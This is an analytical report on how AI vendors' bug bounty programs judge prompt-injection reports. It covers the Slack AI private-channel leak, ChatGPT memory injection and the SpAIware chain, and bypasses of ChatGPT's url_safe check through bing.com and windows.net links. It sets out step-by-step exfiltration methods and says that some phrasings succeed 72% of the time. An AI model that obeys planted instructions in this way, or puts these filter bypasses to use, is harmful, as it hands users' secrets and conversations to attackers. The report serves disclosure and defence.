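Other conditions favor reports of problems that have a specific fix. The safety program runs on Bugcrowd and follows the security program's rules with several additions, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI says it rewards bug fixes and can't reward requests for general product improvements, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. Blocking remote images is a specific fix, but if the only remedy is to train the model further, a triager could call that a general improvement.

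### Rules that do not name injection

Until May 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) took outside reports through a disclosure program on HackerOne whose text mentioned no rewards. The program covered technical vulnerabilities such as misconfigurations, SQL injection and cross-site scripting. It excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and "content issues with model prompts and responses", subject to Anthropic's discretion. In December 2025, the *Responsible Disclosure Policy* on Anthropic's website listed the same technical vulnerabilities.

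None of that wording was specific to planted text. A triager could read "model prompts" as covering any instruction that reaches the model, including one in a stranger's document, while a researcher could answer that a stolen file is not a content issue. Both readings are plausible, but the exclusion gave the triager an easy reason to close the report.

On May 7, Anthropic directed all new reports to its bug bounty program, which it now describes as focused on vulnerabilities in "our infrastructure and code". The program excludes issues related to model content and responses, such as jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. The exclusion no longer mentions prompts or adversarial testing, and its examples suggest that Anthropic mainly has unwanted answers in mind. But the policy still doesn't specify whether a report is in scope when data leaks through a model's response. Such a leak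 can involve both Anthropic's code, which loads an image or fetches a page, and a model response, which puts private data in the address.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays researchers for universal jailbreaks, which are general techniques that reliably get forbidden answers whatever the question. A researcher who reports a leak can't expect a reward there, whereas OpenAI's safety program would consider the same leak if it could be reproduced often enough.

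Anthropic may, at its discretion, pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation, even if it doesn't change the product. Microsoft's 365 Copilot program typically paid nothing for flaws that Microsoft addressed only by updating documentation. Anthropic's policy also applies the old rules to vulnerabilities disclosed before a rule change, so the new wording doesn't entitle anyone to have an older report reopened.

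### The invented report under each set of rules

The table applies each vendor's rules to the shared document that makes an assistant leak a line of mail in four of ten tries. GitHub's assistant doesn't ordinarily read mail, so for GitHub the planted text is in a public issue and the leak is a line of private code.

| Rules | Likely verdict | What the triager still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, severity table | Accepted as theft of another user's data | Whether asking for a summary counts as user interaction |
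| GitHub, general rule for Copilot | Eligible as cross-repository exposure | Whether the assistant or the MCP server is at fault |
| Google, 2023 criteria | Uncertain | Whether a leak clearly meets the general qualifications |
| Google, since October 2025 | In scope as data theft | Whether one line of mail is sensitive |
| OpenAI, safety program | Refused, because 40% is below the floor | Whether to move the report to the security program |
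| Anthropic, since May 2026 | Uncertain | Whether the flaw is in the code or in a model response |

Ten tries are too few to apply OpenAI's 50% floor with confidence. An attack that really works half the time would still fall short in about 38% of ten-try tests, with four or fewer successes. One that works only 40% of the time would succeed at least five times, and so pass, in about 37% of them. With 100 tries, an attack that works 40% of the time would pass less than 3% of the time. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify a number of tries.

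It also doesn't specify what counts as one try. Suppose the attacker shares two such documents, each of which works 40% of the time, and the victim asks about both. If the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds 64% of the time. The researcher could accurately report a success rate of 40% per document or 64% per victim.

The other vendors set no minimum success rate, but they can still reject a report of an attack that works four times in ten. A triager who tries such an attack three times will see it fail every time in about 22% of cases. The file then shows that the triager couldn't reproduce the attack, as it would for a mistaken report. Microsoft requires flaws to be reproducible on the latest version of the product, and Anthropic refuses rewards for reports too vague to reproduce, so it helps if researchers state the success rate and record every attempt.

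It is unclear from Microsoft's table whether a victim who asks the assistant to summarize an attacker's document, but clicks on nothing in it, has interacted with the attack. If the request counts as interaction rather than ordinary use of the assistant, the rating drops from Critical to Important and the top award for information disclosure falls from $12,000 to $6,000.

It is also unclear how much one leaked line of mail matters, since it could be a greeting or a password-reset code. A researcher who shows that the planted text can choose the line has a much stronger case. Under Google's old grid, a report with high probability and medium impact earned $3,133.70 to $5,000, while one with medium probability and low impact earned $100 to $500. The leak could plausibly have been rated either way.

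A report can pass all these tests and still earn nothing because the vendor already knows about the problem. Google does not reward known issues, and it made leaks through Antigravity ineligible for that reason. Microsoft's Copilot program typically does not reward "categories for which Microsoft is actively investigating broad mitigations". Anthropic is preparing a broader fix for bypasses of Claude Code's permission prompt, and warns that it will probably close reports covered by the fix as duplicates. Such rules keep vendors from paying repeatedly for one weakness. Microsoft's wording could cover almost any injection report, since the company is always working on defenses, but that reading would contradict its severity table, which gives injections that steal data the highest rating.

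### How many reports lead to a change

Google says that in the first year after it set out its AI criteria, it received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products and paid more than $50,000 in rewards for AI reports. Roughly one in six reports led a product team to mitigate the problem, a rate Google described as similar to that of its wider reward program.

The count is from 2024 and doesn't separate injections from jailbreaks, leaked training data and other complaints. Google noted that many researchers were finding bugs outside the program's scope, particularly jailbreaks. It said it excludes jailbreaks because they usually affect only the user's own session, they are hard to tell apart when deciding who reported one first, and a model may have infinitely many of them. The last two reasons also apply to planted text, which helps explain why the rules base payment on the damage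 instead.

Google's newer figures cover reports and payments but not fixes. By October 2025 it had paid more than $430,000 for AI issues. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* records that an invitation-only event for AI bugs in Tokyo that April led to more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. If the two totals overlap, invited researchers at a single event earned most of the money, and little can be inferred from the totals about how Google would treat an unsolicited report.

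Triagers also have far more to read than they did when Google set its criteria. In *Expanding Transparency*, Google counts 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023 and says the average report is three times as long, because researchers now use AI agents to find flaws and write them up. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Google had stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its program for open-source software because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed reviewers. Reports about AI assistants go to a different program, but the same tools produce reports for both. Anthropic already reserves the right to close theoretical reports written by AI as "Not Applicable".

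A larger volume of reports gives triagers a reason to quickly close any whose first lines resemble a familiar injection demonstration. Outsiders will have difficulty checking whether this happens. From December 2026, Google will automatically publish new reports in its main program that earned $10,000 or more, after it has fixed the flaw. Readers will be able to see which arguments succeeded in the highest-paid reports, but the policy doesn't cover reports Google rejected.

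## The argument from intended access: Slack AI and private channels

Vendors rarely publish the reports they reject, but researchers sometimes do. In August 2024 the security firm PromptArmor published one about Slack AI, a feature of the workplace messaging service Slack that answers questions using a company's own messages. PromptArmor showed how an attacker could use it to get a secret from someone else's private channel. Slack replied that the behavior was intended, but patched the product the next day.

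### How the secret left the channel

A company's staff share a Slack workspace, which is divided into channels. Any member of the workspace can find and read a public channel without joining it, but only members of a private channel can read that channel. When someone asks Slack AI a question, it searches the messages that person is allowed to read and gives the most relevant ones to a language model, which writes the answer. Slack explains in an engineering post that it fetches the data with the asking user's permissions and that "only you can see the output".

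PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes the attack step by step:

1. The victim saves an API key, a kind of password that programs use to log in to a service, in a private channel with no other members.
2. The attacker, who has an account in the same workspace, creates a public channel with no other members and posts an instruction there.
3. The victim asks Slack AI for the key. The search finds both the victim's note and the attacker's message, and passes them to the model together.
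4. The model follows the attacker's instruction. It answers with an error message and a link labeled "click here to reauthenticate", and it puts the key into the link's address.
5. The victim clicks the link, which delivers the key to the attacker's server.

The attacker's message opened with the name of the key, so that a search for the key would find it. The rest told the model to write the error message and to replace a placeholder word in the link with "the other key". The attacker didn't need to know the key's value or which channel it was in, but did have to guess what the victim would ask about. The search also returned other messages about API keys, so PromptArmor suspected that an attacker might get secrets without naming them, but did not demonstrate this.

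Slack AI's answers include numbered citations that link to their source messages. In this case, the only citation linked to the victim's own private channel, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. A victim who checked the source would have found only their own note. The one visible clue was the link's address, which appeared when the victim hovered over the link.

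PromptArmor also demonstrated a phishing attack. The planted message took effect when someone asked Slack AI to summarize their manager's messages. Slack AI then showed a link with the same label, but with no private data in its address. This time the citation pointed to the attacker's channel, and PromptArmor concluded that the citations were fairly random.

### From report to patch in six days

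PromptArmor reported the problem on August 14. On August 15 Slack asked for more information, and PromptArmor sent additional videos and screenshots and said it intended to publish. Slack asked another question on August 16, and PromptArmor answered it. On August 19 Slack replied that it had reviewed the report and, in PromptArmor's paraphrase, deemed the evidence insufficient.

PromptArmor published its account on August 20. Slack (2024) says it deployed a patch the same day and announced it on August 21. SC Media dates the patch to August 21, probably because Slack announced it that day.

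Neither company has mentioned any new technical evidence that reached Slack between the rejection and the patch. The obvious change in that time was that customers could read about the attack. Slack's engineers may already have been reconsidering, but the company hasn't said so.

Under Slack's bug bounty rules as revised on March 11, 2026, a researcher needs Slack's explicit approval to publish a submission, whatever its status. The rules may have been different in 2024, and PromptArmor doesn't say whether it reported through the bounty program. But a researcher who reported through that program today and published as PromptArmor did would be breaking its rules.

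### What the intended behavior covered

In the part of Slack's reply that PromptArmor quotes, the company says the information requested in the first video was in a public channel. It says messages there can be "searched for and viewed by all Members of the Workspace", whether or not they have joined the channel, and calls this "intended behavior".

The statement about public channels is true, and there are good reasons for the design. An employee who asks where to find the travel policy should get an answer even if they never joined the channel where someone posted it. The design also explains why Slack AI could read the attacker's message on the victim's behalf, but not why the attacker could receive the key.

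| Step | What moves | Who receives it | Do Slack's permissions allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search reads the public channel | The attacker's message | The victim | Yes, any member may read it |
| The search reads the private channel | The key | The victim | Yes, the victim belongs to the channel |
| Slack AI shows its answer | A link containing the key | The victim | Yes, nobody else sees the answer |
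| The victim clicks the link | The key | The attacker | No, the attacker does not belong to the private channel |

Slack defended the attacker's message reaching the victim, while PromptArmor had complained about the key reaching the attacker.

One way to test an argument from intended access is to ask whether the person who obtained the data could have read it under the same permissions without the assistant. If the key had been in a public channel, or if the attacker had belonged to the private channel, the attacker could have read it directly, and Slack would have been right to reject the report. In the attack PromptArmor published, the attacker could not have read the key without the assistant, so the argument fails.

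A current Slack help page says that Slack's AI features won't display or use data from private channels that the member asking isn't part of. That promise concerns the person asking, so PromptArmor's attack doesn't break it. The victim asked Slack AI the question, with the victim's own permissions, and the attacker never asked it anything. GitHub's rule for its MCP server has the same gap, since it depends only on whether the user's credentials allowed each step.

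Bhatt, Rajore and other Microsoft researchers argue in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) that an assistant should use only content that all the users involved in an interaction may read. If Alice asks for a draft reply to Bob, the assistant should leave out documents that Bob can't open, unless Alice explicitly agrees to include them.

The rule is harder to apply to Slack AI because the victim wasn't writing to anyone and so appears to be the only participant. To catch the attack, Slack would have to count the author of every message the search finds as a participant. Slack AI could then no longer combine, in one answer, a colleague's public post about a project and the user's private notes on it, which is much of the reason to search both. Checking where the links in an answer lead would restrict the product far less.

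### Weak evidence or the wrong question

Slack's reply, as PromptArmor reports it, gives both insufficient evidence and intended behavior as grounds for rejection. A researcher can address the first with a better recording, but not the second, because the recording would only show the product working as designed.

Slack may have been right to call the video insufficient. If the information in it was in a public channel, the video did not show anything leaving a private one. But in the attack PromptArmor published, the key is in a private channel, so either the video showed something else or Slack misread it.

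Slack could easily have misread the video. To locate the information, Slack relied on "the reference", meaning the citation in the answer, and PromptArmor had found the citations unreliable. If the citation in this video pointed to the attacker's channel, a triager who followed it would have found a public message that began with the name of the API key, and could have mistaken it for the key itself. The attacker's message had to resemble an answer for the search to pick it, and it may have looked like one to the triager too. The first video may instead have shown the phishing attack, where the citation did lead to a public channel and the link contained no private data. Either explanation fits the few sentences that PromptArmor quoted.

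On the day PromptArmor published, Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, took the reply as a sign that Slack did "not yet understand the nature and severity of this problem". The quoted passage supports his reading, since it covers only who may read public messages. PromptArmor was more generous, saying that Slack's security team had responded promptly and tried to understand the issue, and that prompt injection was new and widely misunderstood.

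The two causes probably reinforced each other. A triager asking whether Slack AI read anything the user couldn't read would have seen the product working correctly, even in a perfect video. An ambiguous video would have mattered less to a triager asking where the key went, because the link's destination answers that.

A researcher could remove most of the doubt by using two test accounts and an invented key that exists only in a private channel the attacker's account can't open. A recording of the test would end with the key in the attacker's server log. Repeating the test after deleting the attacker's message would show whether that message caused the leak. Slack's bug bounty rules now require test accounts and prohibit exfiltrating data, but they call for the minimum testing needed to validate a flaw. Sending an invented key out of a test workspace probably complies, because no real data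 leaves.

### What Slack conceded

In its announcement, Slack described an issue that, "under very limited and specific circumstances", let someone with an existing account in the same workspace "phish users for certain data". ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages* quotes a similar Slack statement that an attacker could trick a colleague into sharing sensitive data "by crafting a phishing link".

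In ordinary phishing, the victim hands over the secret, for example by typing a password into a fake login page. PromptArmor's link in the summary of a manager's messages could have worked that way. When PromptArmor used planted text to steal the key, the victim typed nothing. The attacker supplied only a template for the link's address, Slack AI put the key into it before the victim saw the link, and a single click sent the key. Calling this phishing makes it sound like a user's mistake and leaves out what the assistant did.

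Neither statement mentions private channels, prompt injection or the earlier reply. Slack wrote that it launched an investigation "when we became aware of the report", right after mentioning the August 20 blog post. A reader could easily conclude that Slack first heard of the problem that day, although PromptArmor had reported it six days earlier. Salesforce, which owns Slack, did not directly confirm to SC Media that the patched issue was the one PromptArmor had found, but Slack's announcement refers to a researcher's blog post published on the same day as PromptArmor's.

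However, Slack also said in both statements that it had no sign of "unauthorized access to customer data", and it promised in the one to ITPro to notify anyone affected if it found any. If a successful attack would have been unauthorized access, the attacker had no right to the key, which is what PromptArmor had argued. But companies often use this wording after a security report, so it probably wasn't a deliberate concession.

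Slack agreed that a malicious member could obtain sensitive data, and it changed the product to prevent this. It did not publicly concede the argument about the boundary, and it had no need to withdraw what it had written about public channels, which was still true.

Slack hasn't explained what the patch changed. It now lists protections for its AI features that include filtering web addresses to prevent phishing and choosing what the model reads in ways that reduce the risk of prompt injection. Administrators can switch off the content safety filters, which by default are meant to block prompt attacks, but the other protections stay on, according to a Slack guide. Administrators therefore can't turn off the address filter, which makes sense if Slack regards it as the main defense against this kind of leak. Slack doesn't say whether the filter came from the 2024 patch.

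Salesforce's *Build Trustworthy and Intuitive AI Experiences*, written for developers who build their own AI apps on Slack, acknowledges an "inherent risk of prompt injection." It recommends a search setting which it says covers only public channels the user has joined. With that setting, a search would have skipped the attacker's one-member channel. The attacker could still have posted in a channel the victim had joined, but more people would have seen the message there.

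### An insider and a click

The best argument for Slack's initial view is that the attack depended on several conditions. The attacker needed an account in the workspace and had to post the instruction in a public channel. The victim then had to ask a matching question and click the link. An employee who wants to harm a colleague can also send a malicious link directly, without Slack AI.

These are good reasons to lower the severity rating but not to close the report, and the requirement for an insider is the weaker of the two. Private channels exist mainly to keep information from colleagues with accounts in the same workspace. The boundary between users in Windows likewise exists to keep out people who have accounts. PromptArmor adds that insider threats on Slack were not hypothetical, and names Disney, Uber, EA and Twitter among the companies that had suffered leaks through Slack.

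A malicious link sent directly is also less dangerous than one from Slack AI. The victim may distrust the colleague who sent it, and the sender can't include a secret they don't know. Slack AI included the secret in its link, which it gave in reply to the victim's own question.

Needing a click makes the attack less likely to succeed against any one person, but the planted message can stay in place and reach many people. If 50 people eventually ask a question that retrieves it, and each independently has a 5% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. These numbers are invented, and many workspaces will not have 50 people asking about the same key, but a triager who considers only one cautious user will underestimate the risk.

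SecurityWeek reported on an earlier flaw in Slack's Windows app that could have let an attacker steal or manipulate a downloaded file. Slack rated it medium severity because the attack needed user interaction and, in some cases, authentication. Microsoft's severity table also lowers the rating when the victim has to click.

Slack's bug bounty rules of March 2026 show how much a report's outcome can depend on which feature of the attack the triager considers decisive. The rules do not settle how Slack should have rated the 2024 report, and some of their wording may refer to Slack's internal systems rather than a customer's workspace.

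| Feature of the attack | Matching wording in the 2026 rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague obtains a secret without permission | "Unauthorized access to data by internal users" | High |
| The victim has to ask a question and click | "significant user interaction" | Medium |
| The attacker needs an account in the workspace | "attacker access to internal environments" | Low |
| The answer contains a deceptive link | Phishing reports and link injections | Excluded |

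Titling such a report "phishing through Slack AI" makes it easier for a triager to close, even though that description would match Slack's own public wording. The title "a workspace member can read secrets from private channels" describes the same demonstration but puts it among the access control flaws that the program accepts.

The need for a click also came from how Slack AI displayed its answers, and other software on Slack can leak data without one. According to *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, a post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, Slack by default fetches a preview of any link that a user or an app posts in a message, including links that planted text has caused an AI app to write. *Anthropic's Slack MCP Server Vulnerable to Data Exfiltration*, on the same blog, describes this kind of leak in a tool that connects AI assistants to Slack. Rehberger rated it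 7.5 out of 10, or High, and suggested a two-line fix that turns off previews for the tool's messages.

### The untested route through files

An attacker would not need an account in the workspace if they could get the instruction in another way. On August 14, the day PromptArmor sent its report, Slack AI began using uploaded files in its answers. PromptArmor pointed out that an attacker could hide an instruction in white text in a PDF, and that an employee might download the file and upload it to Slack.

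PromptArmor had finished its tests before the change and did not try this. It called the scenario "highly likely" given what it had seen, and advised administrators to restrict Slack AI's use of files until Slack had resolved the problem. TechRadar's *Slack AI could be tricked into leaking login details and more* reported the prediction as fact, saying that hackers didn't need to belong to the workspace. It also reported that attackers could steal uploaded files, whereas PromptArmor had warned about instructions hidden inside them. SC Media noted that the route was untested and asked Salesforce about it, but got no answer.

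PromptArmor's inference is reasonable. If Slack AI passed a file's text to the same model in the same way as a message, the model would have been no better able to recognize it as an attacker's. But the software that extracts text from a PDF might drop hidden text, or the search might rank a long document below a short message that names the key. A test with one file would have shown whether either happened.

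Slack's announcement described only the scenario with an existing account, so it doesn't show whether the patch covered files. A patch that checked the links in Slack AI's answers would have worked wherever the instruction came from, but one that checked the messages going into the model might have missed an instruction in a PDF.

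## The label "model safety issue": ChatGPT's memory on macOS

Slack defended the way its product worked, whereas OpenAI closed a report about ChatGPT in May 2024 by calling the problem a "model safety issue" and not a security vulnerability. Johann Rehberger had shown that a stranger's document could write false notes into ChatGPT's long-term memory. A month later he sent OpenAI a demonstration in which one such note made ChatGPT send the user's later conversations to an outside server. In September OpenAI released a fix for its macOS app that stopped the leak but still let strangers write notes into memory.

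### A check that every app had to make

The leak was older than the memory feature. In April 2023 Rehberger told OpenAI that planted text could make ChatGPT leak private data through image addresses. OpenAI first acted that December, a day after Rehberger was still able to copy a volunteer's conversation in a live demonstration. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, ChatGPT's web page was changed to send each image's address to url_safe, a service on OpenAI's servers, and to load the image only if the service rates the address as safe.

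Willison (2023) called the fix "a bit weird" because OpenAI could have blocked all images from outside sites. The service also let through nine of the 36 addresses Rehberger made, one for each letter and digit. By requesting one image per letter, he leaked the word "hi". He could not tell why the address for "a" passed and the one for "d" did not. The nine that passed, used in pairs, give 81 combinations, enough to encode all 36 characters, although this would be slow and easy to notice.

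The bigger problem was that the check ran in the client (the app or web page on the user's device), so OpenAI had to build it into each client separately. OpenAI's server sent the whole answer, including the image address, and relied on the client to consult url_safe. The usual worry about client checks, that an attacker can alter their own copy, didn't apply because the client belonged to the victim. The iOS app lacked the check in December 2023. Rehberger warned that every client would need its own fix, and in 2024 OpenAI released macOS and Android apps without the check. If the server had removed unsafe images before sending the answer, the new apps would have been protected from the start. Rehberger guessed that OpenAI put the check in the client so that answers could appear as the model wrote them.

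### False notes in the memory

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024. The model saves notes about the user, such as a name or a preference, and the software adds them to the model's input in later conversations. The feature is on by default. In May, Rehberger tested whether a third party's text could make the model save a note, and published the results in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*. He tried three routes:

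- **A document in Google Drive.** Every bullet point in the document became a memory.
- **An uploaded image.** Text in the image also wrote memories.
- **A web page.** ChatGPT refused at first. Rehberger then had the page ask for a picture and a memory together, which worked two or three times.

He could add dozens of notes at once or delete all the user's existing ones. The main sign of a change was a "Memory updated" notice above the answer.

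After OpenAI closed the report, Rehberger publicly asked why. He argued that the attack damaged the integrity of stored data, meaning its protection against improper changes, and that this "has nothing to do with" model safety. Google's rules at the time would have partly supported him, since they covered injections that change a victim's account without the victim noticing. A planted memory changes the account, but the victim might see the notice.

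His report did not show private data leaving ChatGPT. A triager who considered only the gain from the attack could conclude that the attacker had influenced some future answers.

### From a false note to spyware

Rehberger's June report joined the planted memory to the old image leak. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes the chain:

1. The user asks ChatGPT to read an attacker's web page or document.
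2. The planted text makes ChatGPT save an instruction as a memory. It tells ChatGPT to include an image in its answers and to put the conversation into the image's address.
3. The user starts a new conversation about something else. ChatGPT receives the memory along with the question and follows it.
4. The macOS app requests the image without consulting url_safe, and the attacker reads the user's message and ChatGPT's reply in the server's log.

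The demonstration used an invisible image and showed every step from the planted text to the stolen data, which makes it an end-to-end exploit.

Previously, the leak affected only the conversation in which ChatGPT read the planted text, so a careful user could keep private matters out of any conversation that involved a stranger's document. That precaution fails once the instruction is in memory, because ChatGPT also follows it in conversations that contain nothing from a stranger. Deleting the original chat doesn't remove the instruction. The Hacker News quotes OpenAI as saying that users must delete the memory itself.

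Persistence also makes an unreliable injection more dangerous, because the attacker needs only one success. If a page planted a memory on one visit in ten, it would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent visits. Rehberger's first injection text stopped working in July, but he found another that worked and used it in his video.

### A fix before the talk

OpenAI fixed the leak in version 1.2024.247 of the app, before the public knew of the exploit. Rehberger presented the exploit on September 20 at BSides Vancouver Island, a security conference. OpenAI never withdrew its first decision, on planted memories. Al-Sibai's article *You Can Insert False Memories Into ChatGPT, Researcher Finds*, based on reporting by Ars Technica, describes a researcher who escalated until OpenAI "sort of listened". The order of events is right, but readers could easily and wrongly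 conclude that publicity forced OpenAI to withdraw that decision.

Rehberger had already published parts of the attack. His readers knew from December 2023 that OpenAI's phone app lacked the image check, and from May 2024 that a stranger could use text to plant memories in ChatGPT. Before the fix, he also published *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance* on Embrace The Red, in which a planted memory made ChatGPT answer every question with a maintenance notice. He wrote there that he would keep demonstrating that this was a security issue. But he didn't publish the combination of a planted memory with a leak until the fix was out. OpenAI may have expected him to publish that too, since he had published the rest.

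The May report to OpenAI showed a stranger changing what ChatGPT remembered, while the June report showed a user's words arriving on another person's server. Schneier (2024), in *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data*, places the second report a month after the first. The only reason for OpenAI's rejection of the first report in Al-Sibai's account of the Ars Technica story is the label "model safety issue".

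Proof that data could leak was not always enough for a vendor to treat a report as a vulnerability. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (Schwartzman, June 2024) describes two attacks on ChatGPT's browsing tool. OpenAI let the tool open only addresses that appeared in the prompt, so that planted text could not make it build a new address containing private data. Schwartzman's planted text listed one address for each age range and told ChatGPT to open the one that matched the user, which revealed the user's age.

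His other attack sent a postal code. ChatGPT would also open a shortened form of any address in the prompt, so he supplied one long address for each digit of the code and had ChatGPT cut the address's ending to one letter more than the digit. For a 3, it requested the first four letters. ChatGPT opened at most ten addresses per prompt, which limited the attack to ten characters. He also described a two-stage attack using memory, in which one injection tells ChatGPT to note any hint of the user's age and a later one collects it.

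Schwartzman reported this through Bugcrowd, where the reviewer marked it "non applicable". He then tried MITRE, which catalogs software vulnerabilities. MITRE told him it could not list a flaw in a web application that customers don't control.

| Report to OpenAI | What it showed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rehberger, April 2023 | Conversation data leaving through image addresses | Partial fix, December 2023 |
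| Rehberger, May 2024 | A stranger's text writing and deleting memories | Closed as a model safety issue |
| Schwartzman, 2024 | An age range or a short number leaving through the browsing tool | "Non applicable" |
| Rehberger, June 2024 | Later conversations leaving through image addresses | Fixed, September 2024 |

Schwartzman's victim had to paste a large block of the attacker's text into ChatGPT, and each attack yielded little data. These differences may explain the verdict, and the channel may also have mattered. OpenAI had already decided that leaks through images needed repair, and the June 2024 exploit used the same leak in an app that lacked the repair. OpenAI could accept it without changing its mind about memory. Timing is another possible reason, since The Hacker News reports that memory became available to free accounts as well as paid ones in early September.

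### What the fix left open

Rehberger said explicitly that OpenAI had blocked only the route for sending data out of ChatGPT. A website or document could still store whatever memories its author wanted. Al-Sibai asked OpenAI whether it would fix that too, but had received no answer when the article appeared.

The fix did not affect the maintenance-notice attack, because that attack sends no data anywhere. It makes ChatGPT useless until the owner finds the planted memory and deletes it. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, December 2024) classifies this as a loss of availability and the spyware as a loss of confidentiality. With his complaint about integrity in May, Rehberger had now tied planted memories to all three properties that information security conventionally protects.

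He had also shown at the Black Hat Europe conference that a planted memory could give an attacker remote control of ChatGPT by making it repeatedly fetch new instructions from the attacker's server, so the attacker doesn't have to decide in advance what to steal.

### Planted memories in 2025 and 2026

Tenable, a security company, began reporting a new set of problems to OpenAI in December 2024. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (November 2025) describes seven vulnerabilities and techniques:

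| Technique | How it works |
|---|---|
| Comments on trusted sites | The attacker leaves instructions in a blog's comments, and ChatGPT reads them when it summarizes the post |
| Search results | ChatGPT finds the attacker's page while answering an ordinary question |
| One-click link | A link to ChatGPT carries a prompt that runs when the user opens it |
| url_safe bypass | Links through bing.com always pass the check and redirect to the attacker's page |
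| Conversation injection | The browsing model writes instructions that ChatGPT later follows |
| Hidden content | A display bug conceals part of the answer from the user |
| Memory injection | The browsing model gets ChatGPT to save a memory |

OpenAI had tried to isolate untrusted pages by having ChatGPT pass them to another model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's memories. But SearchGPT's answer returned to the conversation, where ChatGPT treated it as something it had written itself. An attacker could therefore instruct SearchGPT to write an instruction for ChatGPT, which did have access to the memories. The isolation would have worked only if ChatGPT had also treated SearchGPT's answer as untrusted.

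Tenable combined these techniques to repeat Rehberger's spyware attack in a different way. It planted a memory instructing ChatGPT to include private information in every response, and used a set of Bing links, one per letter, to get that information past url_safe. Tenable shows this attack on ChatGPT 4o and says several of its demonstrations also worked on ChatGPT 5, but it does not illustrate the memory attack on that model.

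OpenAI responded slowly, and Tenable records no label for the reports. Tenable said it could not use Bugcrowd, and OpenAI's support staff replied that the bounty program was the only way they could help. A staff member then confirmed that Tenable was using the right address, and Tenable sent its full report on December 30. The timeline in Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* ends with six unanswered requests for a status update, and the flaw was unpatched at publication. The timeline in Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) ends much the same way. Tenable rated both flaws only Medium. By November 2025 it had worked with OpenAI on fixes for some of the problems.

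Rehberger also found a way around url_safe. The check accepted windows.net, a Microsoft domain where anyone can rent storage and read its access logs. He rented some, and planted text sent him the user's recent chat history, which ChatGPT now carried in its input alongside the memories. He reported the bypass in October 2024 and published it on August 1, 2025, in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*. He also noticed that the check no longer ran visibly in the client, so OpenAI may have moved it to the server, as he had recommended in 2023. That move would not have stopped the attack while the list of approved sites included one whose logs an attacker could read.

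In January 2026 OpenAI described a stricter rule. ChatGPT may automatically load an address only if a separate web crawler, with no access to conversations, has already found that exact address in public. Any other address needs the user's approval. An address that contains someone's private data is unlikely to have appeared in public, so the rule doesn't depend on a site's reputation. OpenAI adds that the rule does not guarantee that pages are free of harmful instructions.

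The rule did not stop every leak. On February 3, Yang, Na and Choi got ChatGPT 5.2 to send them a fictitious user's birthday (*An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, 2026). Their scenario assumes that the birthday is in the chatbot's memory and that the user only asks for a summary of a web page. Hidden instructions on the page sent ChatGPT to a second page with text designed to overcome its refusal. Five seconds after ChatGPT opened the first page, the birthday appeared in the server log as part of an address. Either OpenAI's check did not apply to that request or the address passed it.

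This attack stole from memory without the researchers having to plant anything there. Persistence also remained a concern. The security company Radware (2026) announced ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT that can persist, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. Radware had reported it through Bugcrowd in September 2025, and OpenAI released a fix on December 16, according to SecurityWeek.

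OpenAI has since added an optional lockdown mode that uses fixed rules to limit how data can leave ChatGPT. Willison welcomed it but inferred that the default settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker.

### Accidents and adversaries

A vendor could reasonably send reports of planted instructions to a separate safety process. Rehberger himself accepts in *Trust No AI* that prompt injection has no deterministic fix. If the remedy is more training, the work belongs to the people who train the model, and a security ticket could stay open indefinitely.

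The injection also works only some of the time. On ChatGPT 5.3, Yang and colleagues compared two ways of phrasing a planted instruction. Text falsely presenting the user's task as already complete worked in 4 of 136 attempts (3%), while text directing the model to treat the conversation so far as an example and continue the pattern worked in 121 of 168 (72%). An engineer could reproduce a report that used the second phrasing and fail to reproduce one that used the first, though both describe the same weakness. An odd memory may also be an ordinary model error with no attacker involved, since Rehberger noticed that ChatGPT sometimes calls its tools at random.

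In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* (October 2025), Rehberger replied, "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." He wrote this after Anthropic had closed one of his reports under the same label.

His distinction exposes a flaw in the statistical argument. An average failure rate is a fair measure of accidents, but Willison's objection to percentages concerns deliberate attacks. By Yang and colleagues' figures, a vendor that tested only the fake completion would have measured a 3% risk, while an attacker using the other method would have succeeded 72% of the time.

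The slogan doesn't match how AI companies divide the work, though. Their safety teams also handle jailbreaks, which would be security matters by Rehberger's definition. A planted memory changes someone else's account, which is a better reason to call it a security issue than the presence of an attacker.

The argument that no patch exists is weaker for memory than for prompt injection in general, because OpenAI could have fixed the memory tool even though it had no fix for the model. In May 2024 Rehberger recommended asking the user before saving a memory once a stranger's text has entered the conversation, requiring confirmation before deleting all memories, and limiting how many the model can save at once. None of these changes needs retraining, and ordinary software can enforce them even when planted text has fooled the model. Confirmation would have made the feature less convenient, since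 it is meant to pick up useful details without being asked, and Rehberger says OpenAI decided against it.

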